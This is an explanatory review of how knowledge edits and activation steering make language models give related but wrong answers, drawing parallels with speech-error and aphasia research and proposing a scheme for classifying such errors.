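# Substitution errors after knowledge editing and steering: what they reveal about how language models retrieve facts

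## How a language model recalls a fact, and how editing and steering change it

Large language models store many facts in their weights, the numbers learned during training. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a model continues with "Paris". Researchers can change such an answer without retraining the model. A knowledge edit is a small change to the weights, meant to replace one fact and leave the rest alone. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. After either intervention, the model may make a substitution error, answering a question with a real but wrong entity that is related to the right answer, the subject of the question or the edit. These answers are fluent and often confident.

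*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that made GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, place the Eiffel Tower in New York. When a prompt also mentioned the Eiffel Tower, the edited model tended to place the Pyramids in New York too, although it had placed them in Egypt before the edit. Edits do little harm when the prompt names only a neighbouring subject, such as the Louvre. In such cases, GPT-J rates the true answer above the one the edit installed about 82 per cent of the time before editing and about 80 per cent after. So the older facts seem mostly to survive in the weights, and the fault lies in retrieving them when the prompt also mentions the edited subject. Wang and colleagues trace this fault to attention, a part of the model described below.

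"New York" is an informative mistake because it can be traced to the edit. Neuropsychologists have long used the word substitutions of people with brain damage to infer which stage of finding a word has failed. It is harder to tell whether the wrong answers of edited and steered models support the same kind of inference. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, not from the strongest systems of 2026, and no study appears to have used one classification for the errors of edited, steered and damaged models.

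### From a prompt to the next word

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-J has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A name or an answer can take up several tokens, so the first token of "Washington" may be "Wash". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J.

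Each layer adds something to the vector at each position and hands on the sum. This running state is the residual stream. In symbols,

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention adds there, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its feed-forward part adds. The usual name for the feed-forward part is MLP, for multi-layer perceptron.

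Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. Each layer has multiple attention heads. At a given token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then brings in a mixture of their states in proportion to those weights. The state at "Tower" can therefore contain information about "Eiffel", but not about the words "is located in" that follow. The MLP works on each position separately, multiplying the state by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

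After the last layer, an output layer turns the state at the final token of the prompt into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The first token of the answer is either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

### The three steps of recall

A stored fact can be written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model gets from the subject and relation to the object.

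1. **Enrichment.** Over the early layers, the MLPs write many attributes of the subject into the state at the subject's last token. For the Eiffel Tower these might include Paris, France, iron and tourism. Nothing has yet selected among them.
2. **Transfer.** Information about the relation moves from the words that express it ("is located in") to the last token of the prompt, where the model will make its prediction.
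3. **Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention at that last token uses the relation to pick the matching attribute out of the enriched subject state. The answer "Paris" now appears in the state from which the model predicts.

Geva and colleagues arrived at this outline by blocking parts of the computation in GPT-2 and GPT-J and observing what failed. Attention carried out the extraction in roughly 70 per cent of the predictions they examined, so the outline describes the usual route but not the only one.

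The outline suggests that faults in enrichment and extraction might produce different errors. If enrichment fails, the wrong information should be present at the subject regardless of the question. If extraction fails, the right information should still be there, but the model takes the wrong item from it or takes an item from the wrong subject. Real errors may not fall clearly into one category, since a change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer.

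### Editing a fact with ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, the best-studied way of editing a single fact. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The first half of the MLP produces a vector $k$, the key, and $W$ multiplies it to give $Wk$, the value that the MLP adds to the residual stream. If $k$ encodes the Eiffel Tower, then $Wk$ carries what this layer has stored about the tower. To change a fact, ROME finds the subject's key, computes a value that would make the model produce the new object, and alters $W$ so that it maps the key to that value. The new object is the edit target, and the object the model gave before the edit is the original answer.

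To compute the key, $k_*$, Meng and colleagues had the model generate 50 random openings of two to ten tokens and put the subject after each. They ran the model on these texts, recorded the key at the subject's last token in the chosen layer, and took the average. Averaging removes most of what the openings contribute, leaving a key that represents the subject and contains almost nothing about any particular question.

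The value, $v_*$, is the result of an optimisation. ROME searches for a vector $z$ which, in place of the MLP's normal output at the subject's last token, makes the model predict the edit target. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $o_*$ is the edit target, $p$ is the factual prompt, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the random openings. $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, and $P$ gives those of the unaltered model. The first term falls as the edit target becomes more likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Its prompt, $p'$, has the form "The Eiffel Tower is a", so this term discourages solutions that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the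 tower is. Both terms depend only on the model's output, so $v_*$ need not resemble a value that the model would have learned in ordinary training.

The third part is the change to the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$W$ is the original second matrix of the MLP and $\hat{W}$ is the edited one. The columns of $K$ are keys the layer already uses, and $C = KK^{\top}$ summarises which directions are common among them, where $\top$ marks a transpose. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, $C^{-1}$, reduces the weight of those common directions. The vector $\Lambda$ is the gap between the wanted value $v_*$ and the present value $Wk_*$, divided by a scaling factor. A column vector times a row vector makes a matrix of rank one, which explains the name.

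Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the same algebra gives

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor $s(k)$ measures how closely a key $k$ matches the edited key $k_*$. It equals 1 for $k_*$ and is near 0 for keys that have little in common with it. An edit therefore mainly affects keys similar to $k_*$, and a key that partly resembles $k_*$ receives part of the change.

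### Other ways to edit

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several MLP layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J). It recomputes the keys at each layer because changing one layer alters the input to the next. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the weight change onto the null space of a large sample of keys to be preserved before applying it. The null space consists of the directions in which a change has no effect on those keys, so their values stay almost exactly as they were.

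The fine-tuning baseline for these methods continues training the model on the new fact, often updating only one layer, with no explicit key to confine the effect. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), trains small auxiliary networks to convert the raw gradient of such fine-tuning into a more targeted update. In-context editing changes no weights and instead puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples. In the variant that *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, some examples state the new fact, some rephrase it, and others show a similar fact that should stay the same. In-context editing is not strictly a knowledge edit, but experiments often compare it with methods that are.

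### Steering

Steering replaces a state in the residual stream with a shifted one:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the state at some layer and token position, $v$ is the steering vector, a direction of the same length as $h$, and $\alpha$ is a number. (This $v$ has no connection with ROME's $v_*$.) The layers above then work on the shifted state, and the weights stay as they were.

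The commonest recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. One collects examples with some property and matched examples without it, records the model's state for each, and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

This method is called contrastive activation addition. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) had earlier used a single pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. Some features correspond to recognisable topics or places, and a researcher can add one of them to the stream as $v$.

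Most steering work aims to change behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, but steering can also change the facts a model states. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) took sentences that placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, replaced "Paris" with "Rome", and derived a direction from the contrast between the two versions. When they used this direction to steer a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it placed the tower in Rome but, in their example, still placed the Louvre in Paris.

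Subtraction keeps whatever separates the two sets of examples, including differences the researcher did not intend. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from multiple-choice questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. On that dataset, steering mostly favoured the original letter over the meaning it had stood for, though on another dataset it favoured the meaning. A wrong answer after steering may therefore come from an unintended difference captured in $v$.

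The sign of $\alpha$ determines whether steering pushes towards the property or away from it, and its size determines how strongly. The same value of $\alpha$ can have a different effect in different models, and even in different layers of one model, because the typical length of $h$ varies. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) therefore also reports the length of $\alpha v$ as a fraction of the average length of $h$. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters that the preference for the target concept rises almost linearly while $\alpha$ is small and then levels off. Output is most coherent and on-task near $\alpha = 0$ and gets worse in either direction. Substitution errors are fluent, so they occur before steering is strong enough to make the text incoherent.

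### Reading and copying internal states

The next-word probabilities show only where the computation ended up. Two techniques give a view of the states along the way.

The logit lens passes a state from a middle layer directly through the output layer, as if it were the final state, to produce a ranking of words. When Geva and colleagues did this with GPT-J's state for "Joe Montana" at layer 22, the high-ranking words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The reading is approximate, because the output layer is fitted to final states, and it is least reliable in the early layers. An attribute missing from the high-ranking words may still be present in the state in a form that the lens does not detect.

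Patching tests how a model's internal state affects its answer. The researcher runs the model twice, copies the state at one layer and position from the first run into the second, and sees how the answer changes. Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to choose where ROME should intervene. They ran GPT-2 on "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, which made "Seattle" less likely. In further noisy runs, they restored one clean state at a time. If restoring a state brings "Seattle" back, that state carries something the answer depends on. The two runs can also come from an edited and an unedited version of a model, so patching is well suited to finding where an edited model goes wrong.

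### When an edit acts and when steering acts

Xu and colleagues write weight changes and steering in a common form. A change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix adds $\Delta W h$ to the output, where $h$ is the matrix's input, so the addition depends on the input. Steering adds the same vector $v$ every time. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small weight changes with small shifts in the activations that enter an MLP. To a first approximation, their effects have the same form except for one term, which comes from changing the MLP's second matrix, the one ROME edits. Steering after the MLP can supply that term, but in general only if the added vector varies with the input, so a fixed $v$ is not enough.

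A ROME edit takes effect where its key is matched, and the key represents the subject and depends little on the relation. Wang and colleagues found that edited models give the new object in answer to unrelated questions about the same subject, producing sentences such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York". In the failures that *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) illustrates, the new object tends to follow both "is" and "is not". The edit can also affect questions about other subjects. If a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks about the Pyramids, the key matches at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the edited layer writes its new value there, and attention at the end of the prompt can pick it up.

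Plain steering has no such condition and adds $\alpha v$ at every position the researcher chooses, whatever the token is. The original activation addition used a single token position, while contrastive activation addition applies the vector at every token the model generates (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). The same vector can change some answers more than others, because the later layers work on the sum of the vector and the existing state, a dependence that *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) also points out. For example, a vector that steers towards Rome may change the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, but not its answer about the Louvre.

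Some newer methods steer the model only under certain conditions. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) first uses a scope detector to check whether a prompt concerns the edited fact. If it does not, the model runs unchanged.

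## What speech errors and aphasia show about word retrieval

A person who looks at a picture of a cat and says "dog" has correctly pronounced a real word, but the wrong one. Linguists and neuropsychologists have studied such mistakes for more than half a century because a near miss suggests that part of the search for the word went right. Their work settled some questions about how people retrieve words, but it also showed how hard it is to infer the cause of an error from the wrong answer alone. The same difficulty arises with edited and steered language models.

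To name a picture, a speaker chooses a word by its meaning and then finds its sounds. Neither step corresponds to enrichment or extraction in a model, but researchers can use the same reasoning for both speakers and models, inferring which step failed from the kind of error.

### Slips of the tongue and the two steps

Victoria Fromkin argued in 1971 that slips of the tongue follow rules, based on slips she had recorded in everyday speech. Sounds, parts of words and whole words move as units, and the result is almost always pronounceable in the speaker's language. In 1975 Merrill Garrett used another large collection of slips to show that word exchanges and sound exchanges follow different rules. Swapped words, as in "put the oven in the pie", usually belong to the same part of speech and can come from different phrases. Swapped sounds, as in "queer old dean" for "dear old queen", usually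 come from words that are close together, and the words' part of speech matters little. Garrett concluded that speakers first arrange words according to grammar, without regard to sound, and arrange the sounds at a later stage.

When speakers say the wrong word, it may share a category with the intended word but sound nothing like it, such as "tiger" for "lion", or share only its sound, such as "pacifically" for "specifically". These observations led to a two-step view, in which a speaker first chooses a word by its meaning and then retrieves its sounds. Psycholinguists call the entry chosen in the first step a lemma. Someone with a word on the tip of the tongue seems to be stuck between the steps. They can describe what the word means, and sometimes give its first letter, but can't say it. The review *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* interprets this as finding the lemma but not the sound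 form.

Willem Levelt, Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer worked out the most detailed serial version of this account in 1999. In their theory, several lemmas compete, and only the one selected activates its sounds. According to the review *Word Production*, they held that a theory should be judged by how well it explains normal speech rather than by its infrequent errors. This view led many researchers to measure how long people take to name pictures correctly.

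Schriefers, Meyer and Levelt (1990) asked people to name pictures and played them a spoken word at about the time each picture appeared. A word related in meaning to the picture's name slowed naming if it began 150 milliseconds before the picture appeared. A word related in sound sped up naming if it began when the picture appeared or 150 milliseconds later. Meaning therefore affected naming earlier than sound did, as the two-step view predicts. This evidence comes from naming times rather than speech errors.

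### The dispute over feedback

Gary Dell's account, developed from the 1980s onwards, has the same two steps but lets activation flow in both directions. As "cat" becomes active, so do its three sounds, which pass activation back to every word that contains them. "Mat" and "rat" both receive some of this activation, but "rat" also receives activation from the features of meaning it shares with "cat". "Rat" is therefore supported by both meaning and sound, while "dog" is supported only by meaning and "mat" only by sound.

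Mixed errors, in which the wrong word resembles the right one in both meaning and sound, can test whether sound plays a part in choosing a word. Suppose a tenth of the animal names a speaker might say instead of "cat" sound like it. If sound plays no part, about a tenth of the animal errors should sound like "cat". The actual share tends to be higher. Griffin and Wangerman (2013), in *Parents Accidentally Substitute Similar Sounding Sibling Names More Often than Dissimilar Names*, cite evidence of this excess in collections of slips and in picture naming by healthy and aphasic speakers, though they note a conflicting result.

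Defenders of the serial account attribute the excess of "rat" over "dog" to checking rather than retrieval. They argue that speakers check their words before saying them, and that a wrong word is most likely to pass if it is close to the right one in both meaning and sound. In a compromise account, known as cascading, activation reaches the sounds of words that lose the competition but does not flow back from sounds to words. Mascelloni, McMahon and colleagues write in *Mediated phonological–semantic priming in spoken word production* that researchers agree on the two steps but still dispute whether activation flows between them serially, in a cascade or interactively. Their experiment, on naming pictures in the presence of distracting words, favours the cascade.

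Both sides accept that mixed errors are common, but they draw opposite conclusions from them. Counting errors can therefore establish that an effect exists without identifying its mechanism.

### The naming test and its categories

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with aphasia make enough naming errors that researchers can count them for each person. The standard test in this research is the Philadelphia Naming Test, a set of 175 black-and-white drawings of familiar objects. A scorer assigns the first complete response to each drawing to one of six categories.

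| Category | Definition | Response to a picture of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the expected name | cat |
| Semantic error | a real word related in meaning only | dog |
| Formal error | a real word related in sound only | mat |
| Mixed error | a real word related in both | rat |
| Unrelated error | a real word related in neither | log |
| Nonword error | not a word of the language | cag |

The scoring scheme in *Anterior Temporal Involvement in Semantic Word Retrieval* (Schwartz, Kimberg and colleagues, 2009) counts five kinds of error as related in meaning: another member of the category ("car" for a bus), a narrower term ("rose" for a flower), a broader term ("jewelry" for a necklace), a near-synonym ("toad" for a frog) and an associate ("milk" for a cow). The scheme therefore groups "milk" with "car", although they are quite different mistakes, since milk is not the same kind of thing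 as a cow.

The threshold for counting an error as similar in sound to the target is also a convention. Tochadse, Halai and colleagues (2018), in *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors*, treat a nonword as related to the target if it keeps, for example, the first or last sound, or at least 30 per cent of the sounds in any position. The textbook chapter by Stark and Doedens, in *Speaking and its disorders in adults*, puts the usual threshold at about 50 per cent. Some responses, such as silence, a description of the object or a misreading of the drawing, fit none of the six categories. Silence is common in aphasia, and Dell, Lawler and colleagues (2004), in *Models of Errors of Omission in Aphasic Naming*, modelled it most successfully when they treated it as largely independent of spoken errors.

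### Two parameters for a damaged speaker

Dell and his colleagues turned the interactive account into a computer model whose output falls into the same six categories. The model contains a handful of words. A layer of semantic features lies above them, and below them lies a layer of sounds, divided into opening consonants, vowels and closing consonants. At each time step the activation $a_j$ of a unit $j$ becomes

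$$a_j(t+1) = (1-q)\,a_j(t) + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i(t) + \varepsilon_j(t)$$

where $q$ is the rate of decay, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $i$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise. Naming a cat begins with a jolt of activation to the cat's features. Activation spreads for a fixed time, and the most active word wins. That word then receives a jolt of its own, activation spreads again, and the most active sounds become the response. Because of the noise, a wrong unit sometimes wins.

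Semantic and unrelated errors can arise only in the first step, where the model selects a word. Nonwords arise in the second, where it assembles the sounds. Formal errors can arise in either step, because the model may select "mat" in the first or get a single consonant wrong in the second.

In the first version fitted to patients, published in 1997, damage either weakened every connection equally or made activation decay faster throughout the network. Foygel and Dell replaced this in 2000 with two separate connection strengths, $s$ between features and words and $p$ between words and sounds. Each patient gets the pair of values that best reproduces their mix of responses. A healthy speaker has values between about 0.04 and 0.06, and lower values mean more damage.

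In 2006, Schwartz, Dell and three co-authors fitted this model to 94 people with long-standing aphasia, not selected for particular symptoms. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues report in *Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping* that it accounted for 94.5 per cent of the variance in the patients' response patterns. The root mean squared deviation between observed and predicted proportions was 0.024, so the model was typically off by two or three percentage points. For a later group of 103 patients, the average was 0.023.

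One patient from the 2006 group shows what a fairly poor fit looks like, with a deviation of 0.045:

| Response | Patient | Model with $s = 0.005$, $p = 0.018$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 21% |
| Semantic error | 7% | 12% |
| Formal error | 15% | 19% |
| Mixed error | 2% | 3% |
| Unrelated error | 29% | 20% |
| Nonword error | 26% | 26% |

The researchers then tested the model on a task they had not used to fit it, repeating real words. They kept the patient's $s$ and $p$ and set a third parameter from the patient's ability to repeat nonwords. The model predicted 98 per cent correct, and the patient scored 97 per cent. The patient could name only a fifth of the pictures but could repeat almost any word, which rules out a general inability to produce the sounds.

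In the group of 103 people, $s$ and $p$ were almost uncorrelated (0.08). Some people had a low $s$ and a near-normal $p$, and others had the reverse. Damage can therefore affect the two steps separately, which is the strongest evidence from aphasia that the steps are distinct.

The fits are weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, a reply to the 1997 version, argued that the model fitted the data poorly and that even a good fit would not establish its builders' claims about feedback and global damage. A version of the Foygel–Dell model without feedback later fitted data from Italian patients as well as the original did. A close match between predicted and observed errors shows that a mechanism could have produced them, but other mechanisms may match them equally well.

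### Why mild damage favours related errors

A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows why weakening a connection produces near misses. The target word has 10 active features, of which a related word shares 3 and an unrelated word shares none. Each active feature sends activation $s$ to every word that has it, and each word also receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The calculation includes no feedback or second step.

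The target then has an average activation of $10s$, the related word $3s$ and the unrelated word 0. The difference between two noisy activations has a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35. The chance that the related word beats the target is therefore

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{10s - 3s}{0.25\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the unrelated word, $10s$ replaces $7s$ in the numerator.

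| $s$ | Related word beats target | Unrelated word beats target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.07 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.04 | 21% | 13% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The weakening reduces the activation that every feature sends to every word by the same proportion, regardless of meaning. At first, errors still tend to be related words, because the related word's activation starts closer to the target's and it takes less noise for it to be selected instead. As $s$ falls from 0.10 to 0.07, the related word's chance of being selected rises by about six percentage points and the unrelated word's by about two. At $s = 0$ the features contribute nothing, so the two words are equally likely to be selected.

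Each of these comparisons involves only two words, but a real vocabulary has far more unrelated words than related ones. If one related word and nine unrelated ones were competing, nine in ten errors would be unrelated once $s$ reached zero. Semantic errors should therefore become more common as damage grows, then less common as unrelated errors replace them. Dell and colleagues report the same pattern in the full model, where moderate values of $s$ produce more semantic errors than near-normal or very low values do. The patient in the table above, with an $s$ of 0.005, made four times as many unrelated errors as semantic ones.

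Any disturbance that lowers the signal without changing the noise will tend to produce related wrong answers, whether or not it has altered the stored knowledge about the item. A related wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of any specific cause. Researchers who damage language models and score them on the naming test can use this tendency as a baseline for comparison.

### One error, several sources

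Alfonso Caramazza and Argye Hillis raised the main objection in their 1990 paper "Where Do Semantic Errors Come From?" They described two patients who made semantic errors when naming or reading words aloud. Both patients understood the words and could write the correct names. Damaged concepts would have caused errors in writing too, so the errors had to arise later, when the spoken form of a word was unavailable and the form of a related word replaced it. Other patients make semantic errors in speech, writing and comprehension, as one would expect if the concepts themselves are damaged. Both kinds of patient can call a cat a "dog" on a naming test, so that error alone does not show whether the concept is damaged.

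Foygel and Dell's model cannot tell whether a semantic error comes from a damaged concept, trouble using an intact concept, or a weak link from meaning to word. In theory, its $s$ parameter measures only that link, but Dell and colleagues acknowledge that fitting assigns every semantic error to $s$. Tochadse and colleagues also found, in 53 patients, that $s$ was less specific than $p$. The $p$ parameter was related specifically to sound errors, while $s$ was related to both semantic errors and omissions, and correlated with auditory working memory as well as semantic ability.

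Researchers disagree about which step some types of error belong to. Dell's model places nonwords in the second step, where the sounds go wrong. *The evolution of word retrieval errors during semantic feature-based therapy* (Scimeca, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) instead links neologisms, which are nonwords that bear little resemblance to the target, to damage to meaning. Stark and Doedens consider the origin of neologisms unclear.

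Comprehension tests can separate some of the sources of semantic errors. In one item of the Pyramids and Palm Trees test, a person sees a picture of a pyramid and chooses whether a palm tree or a pine tree goes with it. The task needs no words, so a low score suggests a problem with the concepts or their use. Schwartz and colleagues used this test and a similar one to refine a map of the brain damage behind semantic errors. On a picture-naming test, their 64 patients averaged 69 per cent correct, against 97 per cent for healthy people. Semantic errors made up only 3 per cent of the patients' responses, and no patient exceeded 12 per cent.

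Schwartz and colleagues divided each brain scan into small cubes and, for each cube, compared the semantic errors of patients with and without damage there. The errors were associated with damage to three areas in the left hemisphere: the front of the temporal lobe, a region towards its back, and part of the frontal lobe. The researchers then repeated the analysis, statistically controlling for the picture-matching scores. The association weakened in all three areas and remained significant only in the middle and front of the middle temporal gyrus, a fold along the side of the temporal lobe.

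They concluded that this area helps to turn concepts into words, perhaps by passing on the finer distinctions needed to choose among close competitors. Together, the two maps also suggest that the 3 per cent came partly from faulty concepts and partly from faulty links between concepts and words. The conclusion about the area is less secure. The review *Networks for proper versus common name retrieval* calls the role of these front temporal structures controversial, because naming failures after damage there seem more often to come with a wider disturbance of meaning. When Dell and colleagues mapped $s$ itself in their 103 patients, they found several separate regions, including frontal areas that other studies link to selecting among memories, which made them doubt that $s$ measures a single function.

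If a cue such as the first sound of a word is enough for a speaker to produce it, the speaker must still have had the word stored. Cues can also lead speakers to the wrong word. David Howard and Virginia Orchard-Lisle reported in 1984 that one patient with severe aphasia tended to answer "lion" after seeing a tiger and hearing the sound "l". The cue gave "lion" the extra activation it needed to be chosen over "tiger", but it could not have damaged what the patient knew about tigers. Steering can have a similar effect in a language model.

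Repeating the test on another day shows whether the same items fail each time. A person should fail to produce a lost word every time, but may produce a hard-to-reach word on some days and not others. Pham, Castro and Lee (2025), in *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia*, write that the prevailing explanation of failed word retrieval after a stroke is difficulty of access rather than loss. This variation can't be seen in the total score. *A Cognitive Psychometric Model for Assessment of Picture Naming Abilities in Aphasia* cites a correlation of 0.99 between two sittings of a naming test, so people can get almost the same number right each time even if they miss different pictures.

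People with an access problem usually have good comprehension but make semantic errors and name things inconsistently. Nozari argues that this profile can arise either because the right word receives too little activation or because its competitors receive too little suppression.

Martin and Dell (2019), in *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits*, used a delay to distinguish two other causes of naming problems, activation that travels too weakly and activation that decays too fast. Participants saw a picture for four seconds and named it when they heard a beep, either one or five seconds after the picture disappeared. The longer wait should help if activation is weak, by giving it time to build up, and hurt if activation decays too fast. Of the 27 people with aphasia whose results they analysed, three did significantly better after the longer wait, including one who rose from 57 to 73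 per cent correct, and three did worse, including one who fell from 77 to 53. The other 21 showed no reliable change. The test gave a clear result for only six people, but a single naming score would have hidden the difference among them.

In all these tests, researchers change something about the task and see which answers change. None of the tests relies on examining the wrong word more closely. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by asking for the fact in another form, adding a cue or repeating the question. They can also inspect and alter the model's internal states, which no one can do with a patient.

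### Calling people by the wrong name

Edited models' wrong answers are mostly names of particular places and people rather than common nouns like "cat" and "bus", so the closest human parallel is getting a person's name wrong.

In 1985 Andrew Young, Dennis Hay and Andrew Ellis published a diary study of failures to recognise people. Their 22 volunteers recorded about a thousand incidents. In 190 of these, the volunteer knew something about the person, such as an occupation, but could not recall the name. No one reported recalling a name without knowing who the person was. People seem to retrieve what they know about someone before they retrieve the name, much as they choose a word before finding its sounds.

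When people call someone they know well by the wrong name, they usually use the name of someone from the same social group. *All my children* (Deffler, Fox and colleagues, 2016) reports five surveys that asked more than 1,700 people in total about times when they had made this mistake or someone had made it with them. Family members were usually called by the names of other family members, and friends by the names of other friends. Similar-sounding names were also swapped more often, but this effect was smaller. In Duke Today's *Slips of the Lip Stay All in the Family* (2016), Deffler says she has been called by the names of her sister, her brother and the family's pit bull. Many respondents had been called by a dog's name, but not by a cat's.

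*Similarities between the target and the intruder* (2015) is about people who repeatedly call one person by another's name. Seventy-two staff and students at a Belgian university and its hospital each described one such error, which had lasted five and a half years on average. In 70 of the 72 cases, the two people had the same kind of relationship to the speaker, such as family or work, and in 68 they were the same gender. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the speaker met them in similar or identical settings. But their faces bore little or no resemblance in over three-quarters of cases. Speakers had known the person whose name they said by mistake for longer than the person they meant, about 13 years against 10. They reported that they usually noticed and corrected the error.

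Studies disagree about how much similar appearance contributes to these errors. Deffler and colleagues found that it had little or no effect. Griffin and Wangerman, who asked 334 people how often a parent had called them by a sibling's name, found more errors among siblings who looked alike. Among people who said the error happened often, 24 per cent also had a name that began with the same sound as their sibling's, compared with 7 per cent of those who said it never happened. The Psychonomic Society's *Roll calling the dog (but not the cat)?* advises caution because all these figures come from memory. People may forget most slips and remember only an unusual one, such as being called by the dog's name.

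Parents who call one child by another's name know which child is which, and most would give the right name a second later. We can learn a lot from the wrong name about how the speaker groups people, but almost nothing about whether the right name is still in memory. People also make such mistakes with celebrities. Griffin and Wangerman cite an experiment in which people who had to name celebrities quickly tended to confuse performers with similar-sounding names, such as Marilyn Monroe and the mime Marcel Marceau.

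## A classification of wrong answers after an edit or steering

Suppose a researcher edits a language model so that the founder of Microsoft becomes Steve Jobs instead of Bill Gates. The researcher then asks which college the founder of Microsoft attended, and the model answers "Steve Jobs". *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate a common failure of edited models. The naming-test categories would class the answer as an unrelated error, because "Steve Jobs" resembles the right answer, Reed College, in neither meaning nor sound. But the answer clearly comes from the edit, so a classification for edited models has to compare a wrong answer with the edit as well as with the right answer.

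No published scheme appears to classify wrong answers from both edited and steered models. The scheme below combines categories from research on editing with scoring rules from naming tests. It describes each wrong answer by its source, whether it fits the question, and its probability.

### Source, fit and probability

In an intrusion, the model gives the edit target as the answer to a question it does not belong to, as with "Steve Jobs" above. In a reversion, the model returns to the original answer after an edit that seemed to succeed. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls such edits superficial and illustrates them with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which went back to its original answer when the prompt changed.

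A neighbour substitution is a wrong answer that would be correct for the same question about a different subject. If the question is who founded Amazon, Larry Page is a neighbour of the right answer, Jeff Bezos, because Page helped to found Google. Mozart is also a person, but he is not a neighbour because he didn't found a company. A wrong-attribute error correctly answers a different question about the same subject, such as "Windows" when the question was who founded Microsoft.

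Any other real name is classed as an unrelated entity. These answers are not substitution errors, but they should still be counted to show how often the model produces names unrelated to the question.

Steering has no edit target, so the classification uses the entity that the steering vector promotes instead. If a vector for "Rome" makes a model put the Louvre in Rome, the error is an intrusion. A vector for a behaviour such as flattery promotes no entity, so the wrong answers it causes can only belong to the other categories.

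An answer fits the question if it is the type of thing the question asks for, such as a person, a place or a year. "New York" fits a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, but not one about its colour. Answers that don't fit are more informative than answers that do, because an answer can fit even if the model ignored everything but the question word. "Steve Jobs", for example, fits any question beginning with "who". If the model answers "Steve Jobs" to "When was Microsoft founded?", the relation has had little influence on the answer.

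It is best to record the probability of a wrong answer alongside the probabilities of the right answer and the original one. Zhang and colleagues record separate probabilities for the edit target, the original answer and the correct answer. The rest of the distribution is also informative. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, damaged a model with random noise and measured how evenly it spread probability over its vocabulary, on a scale where 1 means that every token is equally likely. The average was 0.39 for semantic errors, 0.59 for unrelated words and 0.83 for invented words that did not resemble the target.

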